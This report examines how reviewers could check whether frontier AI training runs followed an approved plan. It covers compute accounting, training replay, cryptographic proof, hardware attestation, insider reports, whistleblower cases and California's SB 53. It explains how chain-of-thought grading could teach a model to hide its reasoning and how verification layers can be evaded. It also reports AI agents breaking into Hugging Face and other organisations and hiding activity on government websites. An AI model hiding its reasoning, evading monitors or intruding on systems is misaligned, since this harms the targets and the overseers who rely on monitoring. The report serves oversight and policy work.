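# Insider reports and sworn certification as evidence that an AI training run followed its approved plan

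## What has to be checked after a training run, and how much can technical evidence show?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what the field can build at the time. A developer makes one through a training run, a computation that keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. In the arrangement considered here, an outside reviewer reads and accepts a description of the run, the approved plan, before the run begins. When the developer presents the finished model months later, the reviewer has to judge conformity, meaning whether what the developer did matches the plan. Any difference the reviewer would have wanted to know about is a departure, whether or not it was intended.

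Evidence about whether a training run followed its approved plan can come from technical verification or from people. Technical verification checks claims about the run using the hardware, the logs, recomputation or the model itself, without relying on anyone's word. People can provide insider reports or certifications. In an insider report, a current or former employee or contractor discloses a departure from the plan. In a certification, a named officer signs a statement that certain facts are true and faces a legal penalty if they are false. How much a reviewer needs to rely on this human evidence depends on how much technical verification can establish.

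### Inside a training run

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pretraining starts from random weights and a collection of trillions of tokens. The software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The measure of badness is the loss. For a sequence x₁…xₙ it is the sum of −log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁…xᵢ). One shift of the weights is an update, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write essentially as

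θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the batch, ηₜ for the step size and sₜ for the optimizer's running memory of earlier steps. Pretraining repeats this update many times. Anyone with enough chips can compute the weights after an update from the weights before it, the batch and the settings, and much of technical verification relies on this.

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of update on smaller, curated material, such as model answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, or often another language model) scores each attempt, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models usually write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The engineer who sets up the run chooses whether the grader reads those notes or only the answer.

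During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Staff can resume from a checkpoint, branch off a variant or discard it, so a run often has several branches instead of a single sequence of checkpoints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer holds as a portfolio of checkpoints, variants and internal research models. The company uses some of these internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them.

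A plan could bind the developer on how much compute it uses, which data it trains on, which stages it runs and in what order, what information the graders receive, which tests it runs at which checkpoint, or who may use an early version internally. The examples from here on use one hypothetical plan with three clauses.

- The compute cap: all stages together use at most 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
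- The biology exclusion: the training data contain no material on making viruses more dangerous to people.
- The grader rule: no grader sees the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

The grader rule matters because developers monitor chains of thought, mostly by machine, to catch a model that is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If graders reward or punish the chain of thought itself, the model may learn to make it look innocent without changing its conduct.

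### What a breach would leave behind

Exceeding the compute cap leaves physical evidence. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶, that leaves 2 × 10²⁶ for everything afterwards. An overrun of one fifth of the cap is 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for a chip of Nvidia's H100 generation, that would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. Work on that scale shows up in electricity use, job scheduler records and invoices. Deciding which compute counts against the cap is harder. Unless the plan specifies whether to include failed attempts that the team restarted and the compute that graders used, a reviewer could measure compute perfectly and still not know whether the run conformed.

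Metering compute would not reveal a breach of the biology exclusion. Ten thousand papers of ten thousand tokens each make 100 million tokens, two millionths of the pretraining data in the example, and the compute spent on them would be too small for any meter to distinguish from noise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, notes in a footnote that a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data falls within the scope of its methods, but a rule about 100% of it may not, because a small amount of compute is enough to break it. The biology exclusion is a rule about 100% of the data. A breach would leave traces in the data files, in any record of which batches went into which update, and perhaps faintly in what the finished model knows.

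A breach of the grader rule may leave almost no trace. The list of training data can stay the same, and the amount of compute used hardly changes. The breach shows up only in the configuration that decides which text goes to the grader and in the log of the grader's inputs, if anyone kept it.

This has happened by accident. In a 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been reading chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning. It found "no clear reductions" in how well monitors could read the affected models, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI saw no clear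 effect even though it knew about the breach and had full access to its own models, so an outsider running similar tests on the finished model, unaware of the breach, would have had little to find.

### The technical layers

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model), gave the first detailed design for checking training rules from the hardware up. In his scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors check that the snapshots on a random sample of chips follow from a declared transcript, while governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock. Shavit had prior approval of training runs in mind as one rule that such monitoring could support. He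 listed total compute, properties of the training data and the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning among the things a monitor might determine, but he did not list what a grader reads. He presented the scheme as a high-level design that isolated open problems, and he excluded small-scale training from it.

Baker and colleagues turned this line of work into a general framework, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They divide verification into four subgoals: confirming that declared work happened as declared, that it satisfies the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Someone who means to cheat will target the weakest point, so the chance of catching a deliberate violation is roughly the lowest of the four detection probabilities. This estimate is too pessimistic for accidental departures, which don't target the weakest point.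 They also describe technical layers that could each cover all four subgoals: security features inside the AI chips, network taps that record traffic between chips, and analog sensors combined with partial re-execution of the work.

They conclude that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. But they assume a severe case, in which a state may have chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies all working together against the verifier. A reviewer in the developer's own country can normally trust some of those firms, and one who is checking only a single run can skip part of the search for hidden data centres. These differences make the problem smaller, though how much smaller depends on the method.

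#### Compute accounting

Compute accounting adds up the work that a set of chips did over a period and subtracts what the declared jobs needed, to find any work left unexplained. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total from outside the chips, mainly with power meters. Warning signs would be a declared job that ran slower than it should have, or chips that drew more power than the job required. The method needs access to the data centre, a full declaration of its jobs and a good model of how efficiently each job ought to run. Building that model is still a research problem. The estimates also have a margin of error. Keeping it small might take a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices across the industry. One sensor per rack is cheaper but less precise.

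This method is the right tool for checking the compute cap, and it could plausibly detect an overrun of a fifth one day. It can't check the biology exclusion or the grader rule. Hardly any outsider could apply it now. Brundage and colleagues call effective compute accounting technically challenging and expect that auditors working at the lower levels of assurance will have to take claims about compute on trust.

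#### Partial re-execution

A verifier can take a saved checkpoint, along with the data and code for the next stretch of training, repeat that stretch, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Doing this for a random sample of stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Baker and colleagues regard the method as promising but incomplete, because a match is not conclusive by itself and the additional tests needed are unfinished. The method also requires trusted machines on which the developer is willing to expose its most valuable secrets.

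*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a signed, append-only record as training proceeds. For every update, the record holds a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash (a short digest that changes if the data change) of the batch. A checking program replays a random sample of updates, about 1% in the experiments. If each update has probability p of selection, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k bad updates is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten bad updates and 95% for 300. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system detected inserted, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the rates that earlier research associates with effective poisoning. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it.

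This is real progress for the biology exclusion, because the record lets a verifier check whether a particular text went into training and confirm when it did not. To be protected against a developer who falsely claims to have left a text out, the verifier must be able to see the training data as well as the model. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The example plan excludes a class of material, so someone must decide which texts belong to that class before any query can start. The largest model tested is 500 times smaller than the one in the example.

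Replaying a training update does not show whether the run followed the grader rule. In reinforcement learning, the update takes scores as inputs. Replaying it can confirm that the software applied those scores correctly, but a different program determined earlier what information the grader received when it produced them. Liu and Sharma say that their system covers only the training process, and they leave other workloads to future research.

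Other designs are further from frontier practice. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays sampled intervals of a run. This requires the training task to be public and to fix the run's whole path in advance, which no frontier developer would accept today. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed records of which data and settings went into a model, and its implementation so far handles classification and regression on tables and images.

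#### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a reviewer that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Proving every training update this way would give the clearest answer of any method, but it would take a great deal of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by whether they prove that a given model produced a given output, that each training step ran on the committed data and weights, or that training had some particular property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, rates proving training as substantially harder than proving a model's output, because training is long and partly random, and each step depends on the one before. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes of proving time per training iteration for VGG-11, a small image network, and conclude that a step-by-step proof for a large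 language model is impractical with current techniques. However, Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title claims that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a property of the finished model instead. The developer first commits to a checkpoint cryptographically, so that it cannot swap the weights later. The auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves what score the committed weights reach on them. For the parts of the computation that the prototype covers, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Proving time does not depend on the length of the training run, because the proof does not cover training. For the same reason, the proof does not show how the model came to reach that score.

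#### Hardware attestation

Attestation is meant to make the chips themselves produce the evidence. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which can then sign certificates recording which code and data produced which result. In principle, this is the technical method that could show whether a run followed the grader rule. A grader model is a program running on a chip, so a trustworthy certificate covering its code and inputs would show whether it received chains of thought.

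Baker and colleagues point to a limited open-source version of such certificates but doubt the hardware it relies on. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD, and flaws in a chip's physical design usually remain until the chip is replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 apiece would cost $120 billion. A domestic reviewer who trusts Nvidia and worries mainly about carelessness could accept weaker hardware than two rival states could, but would still need software that tracks a whole frontier run. The pilots have not come close to doing that. The one Brundage and colleagues describe, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part, used secure enclaves on H100 chips. It covered only the confidential evaluation of small models outside production.

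#### Tests of the finished model

Testing the finished model needs the least access, sometimes only an ordinary programming interface, and evaluators already do it routinely. However, the results don't directly show whether the training run followed its plan. A model may do well on dangerous virology because it learned from forbidden papers or because it pieced the knowledge together from permitted textbooks. It may also do badly despite having seen the papers, because it picked up little from them or because later training taught it to decline. An auditor can also measure the loss on a specific forbidden text, where a suspiciously low value suggests, but does not prove, that the model memorised it. Liang and colleagues' protocol could provide that number without revealing the weights. Capability is at best a loose guide to the compute used, since better algorithms get more out of the same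 number of operations. The closest thing to a test of the grader rule is the set of monitorability evaluations that OpenAI introduced in December 2025, but the company's own accident suggests that a breach may barely show up in tests of that kind.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on what an outside auditor could conclude overall with a given depth of access. The last column of the table below applies the level descriptions to the example plan.

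| Level | Duration and access | Readiness (estimate of January 2026) | Bearing on the example plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface, some internal documents, written statements about training | Achievable at once | All three clauses rest on the developer's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, compute allocation records, subsets of the data, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | A careless breach may turn up if it falls in the sample; undisclosed runs stay hidden |
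| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and training data, compute accounting, authority to examine any system | Perhaps early 2027, given large investment soon | Large undisclosed runs come to light, and auditors can read the grader's configuration |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, short-notice inspections | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition | Evidence stands up against determined deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

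They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Very roughly, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs a million dollars or more. Both can uncover mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to uncover fraud, and at AAL-1 the auditor takes what the company says largely at face value. So even the recommended audits contain a good deal of human testimony, in the form of "written representations" that usually come from people with an interest in the result.

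### What is left for people to answer

Technical checks have improved unevenly since Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Equipment can detect a large overrun of the compute cap better than it can detect other departures from the plan, but only once somebody installs it and the developer opens its data centres. A method for checking the biology exclusion now works at small scale. Nobody has demonstrated a technical check for the grader rule, short of reading the configuration and trusting that the engineers used it.

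But some engineer wrote that configuration, others probably reviewed it, and somebody built the data filter and knows what it let through. Baker and colleagues give this as a reason to add personnel-based layers, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. They judge that these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though they call the reliability unclear. A few employees often already know what a reviewer doesn't. The open questions are whether any of them will volunteer it and whether an executive who signs for the run would have asked them first.

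Few jurisdictions require a developer to get a training plan approved before starting. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but not to submit each run for approval. Checking a run against an approved plan is therefore partly a future task, but the same problem already arises whenever a developer has promised a government, a customer or the public something specific about how it trains a model.

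## Who inside an AI company would know of a departure, and what have insiders revealed so far?

To report a departure, an employee has to know both what the plan required and what happened in the run. At a large developer, different people probably know these two things. The engineer who configures a grader may never have read the plan the reviewer approved, and the policy manager who negotiated that plan may never open a configuration file. A reviewer should therefore ask who could recognise a departure before asking who would report it.

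### Who could see each breach

Developers don't publish charts of who can see what. The table below is an inference from how the work on a run divides.

| Staff | Compute cap | Biology exclusion | Grader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | See which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | See files move, but not what is in them | See that graders ran, but not what they read |
| Data | Know how many tokens pretraining used | Wrote the filter and can inspect what it let through | See little, unless they also prepare tasks |
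| Reinforcement learning | Know the size of their own jobs | May spot forbidden material in their tasks | Wrote the configuration and can read the grader's inputs |
| Security | May notice a cluster nobody declared | See who opened a restricted dataset | See almost nothing |
| Management | Approve the budget and see totals | Know of any decision to waive the rule | Know the rule, but rarely see the code |

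More staff would probably see signs of a breach of the compute cap than of any other clause, but few would recognize it as a breach. If the run went over by a fifth, many people would know that 100,000 chips were busy for another month. To know that the run had passed its cap, someone would have to add up the compute from every stage, including whatever failed attempts and grader compute the plan counts, and compare the total with 5 × 10²⁶. That may be the job of two or three people close to management. A company could enlarge this group simply by telling its infrastructure staff what the cap is.

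Whether anyone knows of a breach of the biology exclusion depends on how it happens. If a manager decides that the filter throws away too much useful material and tells an engineer to loosen it, at least two people know. If the filter fails because a publisher changed its file format, nobody knows, and the data team will go on telling everyone in good faith that the filter is on.

The fewest people would know of a departure from the grader rule: whoever wrote the configuration for one set of tasks and whoever reviewed that change. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers what it labels wild speculation about how this works at Anthropic: many groups build training environments (sets of tasks with their graders) in parallel, each can expose the chain of thought on its own, and perhaps nobody had the job of checking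 all of them.

Secrecy further narrows the group of people who would know of a departure. Developers guard technical details from competitors, and the same rules can keep those details from colleagues. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has passages redacted for the public, but the company gives the full text to an internal stress-testing team and to its technical employees more broadly. That helps a reviewer, because more people can compare the official account with what they remember. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs, which may have the opposite effect. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access and independence. If that happens, Google will have the same number of people working on risk, but fewer of them will be able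 to see the risks.

### Mistakes that nobody had seen

The grader rule is also the clause with breaches on record, and they were accidental. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases that code included preference models, which score answers. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

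Redwood Research counts two more exposures at Anthropic. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training, and Anthropic reported it in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model at release. With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that the company had not decided whether to keep chains of thought away from oversight during training. An approved plan would prevent that sort of confusion by putting the rule in writing, but it would not prevent the bugs.

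According to Redwood Research, OpenAI discovered its accident by building software that detects training on chains of thought and running it over past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In an earlier piece on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought clear of such pressure, and said it had heard that people there put a lot of effort into this. Those people presumably did make the effort, and they had no reason to lie, but an outsider who relied on them would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

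Such errors are not very hard to find if someone looks. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the one in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Its simplest suggestion is to read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The chance that these include at least one exposed episode is more than 99.9% if 8% of episodes are exposed, about 78% if 1.5% are, and about 1% if 0.01% are. Whoever reads them also has to know that a chain of thought in the grader's input is a fault, and Redwood suspects that this may not have been clear to everyone at Anthropic. For rarer errors, it proposes an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes.

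Until someone runs a check like this, no employee can report the error, and executives can honestly certify only that they know of none. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. The Mythos disclosure does not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so the assurance may well be true. But if an officer had signed the same statement about Opus 4.6 before anyone found the bugs, the statement would have been sincere but false, and a heavier penalty for lying would not have prevented it.

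A deliberate departure has witnesses, because somebody orders it and somebody carries it out, but those people have reasons to keep quiet. Nobody knows about an accident at first, though whoever finds it has less to hide. Whistleblower protection and penalties for false statements influence only people who already know something, so a reviewer worried about accidents learns more by asking what the company searched, and how, before anyone vouched for the run.

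### Fewer people behind each change

The number of people who know about the work is also falling, because AI systems now do much of it. Anthropic said in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who leads. Claude's share of the code also doesn't measure its share of the decisions, and people still supervise the work it leads.

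When models write and review code, fewer people may be able to testify about a change. A change to a grader's configuration used to have a human author and a human reviewer, either of whom might remember it a year later. If a model writes the change and another model reviews it, the person who approves it may have read only a summary. Anthropic already lists AI-assisted review of code changes among its safeguards. A manager who wants a filter switched off can also ask a model to do it instead of an engineer, who might have objected or at least remembered the request. It is unclear whether the model would object. Anthropic lists whistleblowing among the model behaviours it has deliberately not tried to fix, because it hasn't done the analysis that a principled fix would need.

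Redwood Research adds that current AI systems mainly try to do well on things that might be checked in training, so they seem likely to miss problems such as an exposed chain of thought.

Automation doesn't have to leave a reviewer with less evidence. If a developer keeps its AI agents' transcripts, it can search them long afterwards, which nobody can do with a colleague's memory. OpenAI's scan found something that its staff had apparently missed. But automation does move evidence from the memories of people who might leave and talk into records that the company owns.

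### Two claims about a specific breach

Very few insiders have publicly alleged that a developer broke a particular commitment about a particular model. In the clearest case, the New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it after publication, which should make a reviewer cautious about quick denials. But GPT-4 had been on the market for more than a year when the story appeared, so the report could inform the next approval but came too late to affect the one it concerned.

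The other claim, about training itself, came from an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum in April 2025. Its author, who claimed to have resigned from Meta over the matter, alleged that the company had mixed the test questions of public benchmarks into the training of its Llama 4 models. Meta denied it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. That is misleading, but it's a different practice from training on the test questions, so his account neither confirms nor refutes the allegation. Because the post was anonymous, nobody could ask its author which files went into which stage of training. A reviewer with access to the data records could have settled the question without knowing who wrote the post.

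### What happens to people who talk

The other disputes are mostly about whether insiders may speak at all. In 2024 it became public that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026), a thinly sourced article, says he apparently gave up a sizable stake. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" open letter, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff report risks without retaliation.

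A similar clause turned up at Google DeepMind in Britain two years later. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that, by his account, nothing changed. On 21 October, after resigning, he posted the clause publicly. The same day another departing engineer, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By early November Google had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires, but existing contracts stay as they are. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would silence colleagues anyway. The timing doesn't prove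 that going public caused the change, but anyone at Google weighing a formal disclosure against a public post will have noticed that the change came only after the post.

The dispute most closely related to training runs is at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces the dismissals to a September article about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three in, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see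 their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on both Redwood Research pieces about chains of thought. The three deny breaking any rules.

Both sides confirm the dismissals but dispute the reason, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they had described in an open letter, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not explain what the breach was. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it was about how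 he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that Korbak had been the technical point of contact. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin points out that OpenAI gave each of the three a different reason in simultaneous meetings, and he suspects a pretext, though he acknowledges the later reporting about a leak inquiry.

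The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post Korbak wrote three weeks before he lost his job, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI says it still welcomes that kind of criticism, and it may mean it. By its own account, it punished the handling of sensitive information. But a useful report of a departure consists of sensitive information about which grader, tasks, model and weeks were involved. An employee at OpenAI can now reasonably conclude that saying in public that AI might kill everyone is safer than telling an evaluator what a configuration file contains.

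In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation and says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Warnings about direction

Most of the insiders who have made news have spoken about where their company is heading. The most widely read was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still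 at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, and members of Congress from both parties called for new rules that week. Coxon's warning was effective as political speech, but it did not report that Anthropic or OpenAI had broken a specific commitment in a specific run.

The same goes for two resignations that Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. At Google DeepMind, Kirsch and Liguori left over military work. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes Turner's fight inside the company against its Pentagon contract.

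David Robinson's case is more interesting for a reviewer because of his role. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks, and oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He was as likely as anyone at the company to have had to ask other teams what they had done and put the answers in writing. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, includes extracts in which Robinson writes that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy, and that as far as he knows he never met a colleague with experience of keeping either safe. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also reports his complaint that the company fixes problems only once they appear.

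His silence is some evidence that he saw no falsified training report, because a man in that position who was angry enough to quit would probably have mentioned one. But he could see only what teams told him, so he wouldn't have known that a grader's configuration was wrong if its owners didn't know. His testimony does help a reviewer estimate how often a company with such habits is likely to make mistakes, and so decide how hard to look for them.

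### How departures and incidents came to light

Outsiders can also look for departures by comparing public documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this and accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

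OpenAI says that it is confident in its compliance, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices line up with regulation. No authority has ruled on the complaint. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, which is about as strong as evidence gets in this field, but that doesn't settle whether their absence breaks the law. The method is also limited because a reader can notice when the company has failed to publish a statement, but not when a published statement is false.

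The table below lists the main departures and incidents involving models that became public between 2024 and 2026, grouped by who first revealed them. It leaves out disputes over contracts and dismissals.

| Event | First came to light through | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India without approval | Insider, through the press | Microsoft confirmed it after a denial |
| Llama 4 and benchmark questions | Anonymous insider | Meta denies it |
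| Exposed chains of thought, Claude Opus 4 | Company | Confirmed |
| Small exposure, Claude Opus 4.6 | Company | Confirmed |
| Exposure in about 8% of episodes, Claude Mythos Preview | Company | Confirmed |
| Exposed chains of thought, OpenAI models | Company, after an automated scan | Confirmed |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Victim | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Company | Confirmed |
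| OpenAI agents probe government websites | Company | Confirmed |
| Missing risk tiers at OpenAI | Outside reading of published documents | OpenAI disputes that it broke the law |

Of the ten cases in the table, companies disclosed six, insiders two, a victim one and an outside reader one. The press uncovered none of them on its own, though it published the India story. Some of these attributions are less clear than the table suggests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably done it, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, for example, describes the incident as an admission by OpenAI. In the government websites case, The Standard reports that a security firm, Asymmetric Security, later described how the agents had hidden their activity.

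The label "company" is also imprecise, because an employee may have noticed Anthropic's bugs and told a manager. In that case, an insider report alerted the company to the bugs before the public heard about them. Redwood Research could only guess at what had happened inside the company.

Five of the ten events concern training. Four of those are accidents that the developers announced, and the fifth is an anonymous claim that Meta denies. Nobody has confirmed a deliberate departure in a frontier training run. There may have been none worth reporting, but the record would look much the same if a few had taken place and everyone involved had kept quiet. Companies find it much easier to disclose a bug than a deliberate departure, and the people who could reveal one have equity, contracts and careers to lose.

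## Which insiders does the law protect, and would a report about a training run be covered?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish insiders for certain kinds of report. Two such laws matter most for AI companies in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a chapter to the state's Labor Code protecting employees who work on catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 of the same code is older and protects almost any employee who reports a violation of law.

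Neither law mentions approved plans, so departing from one is not illegal in itself. Whether the law protects someone who reports a departure depends on what the company had publicly promised, what it said afterwards, how dangerous the departure was, and who received the report.

### What SB 53 makes illegal

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would exceed that threshold during pretraining. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. METR (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that this law and similar ones govern.

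Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No frontier developer of any size may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it.

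An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the remaining approach as trusting companies to manage risk while giving government the means to check their claims. Without mandatory audits, checking those claims depends more on employees.

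### The whistleblower chapter, step by step

The chapter starts at section 1107 of the Labor Code. It protects a covered employee, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
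- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

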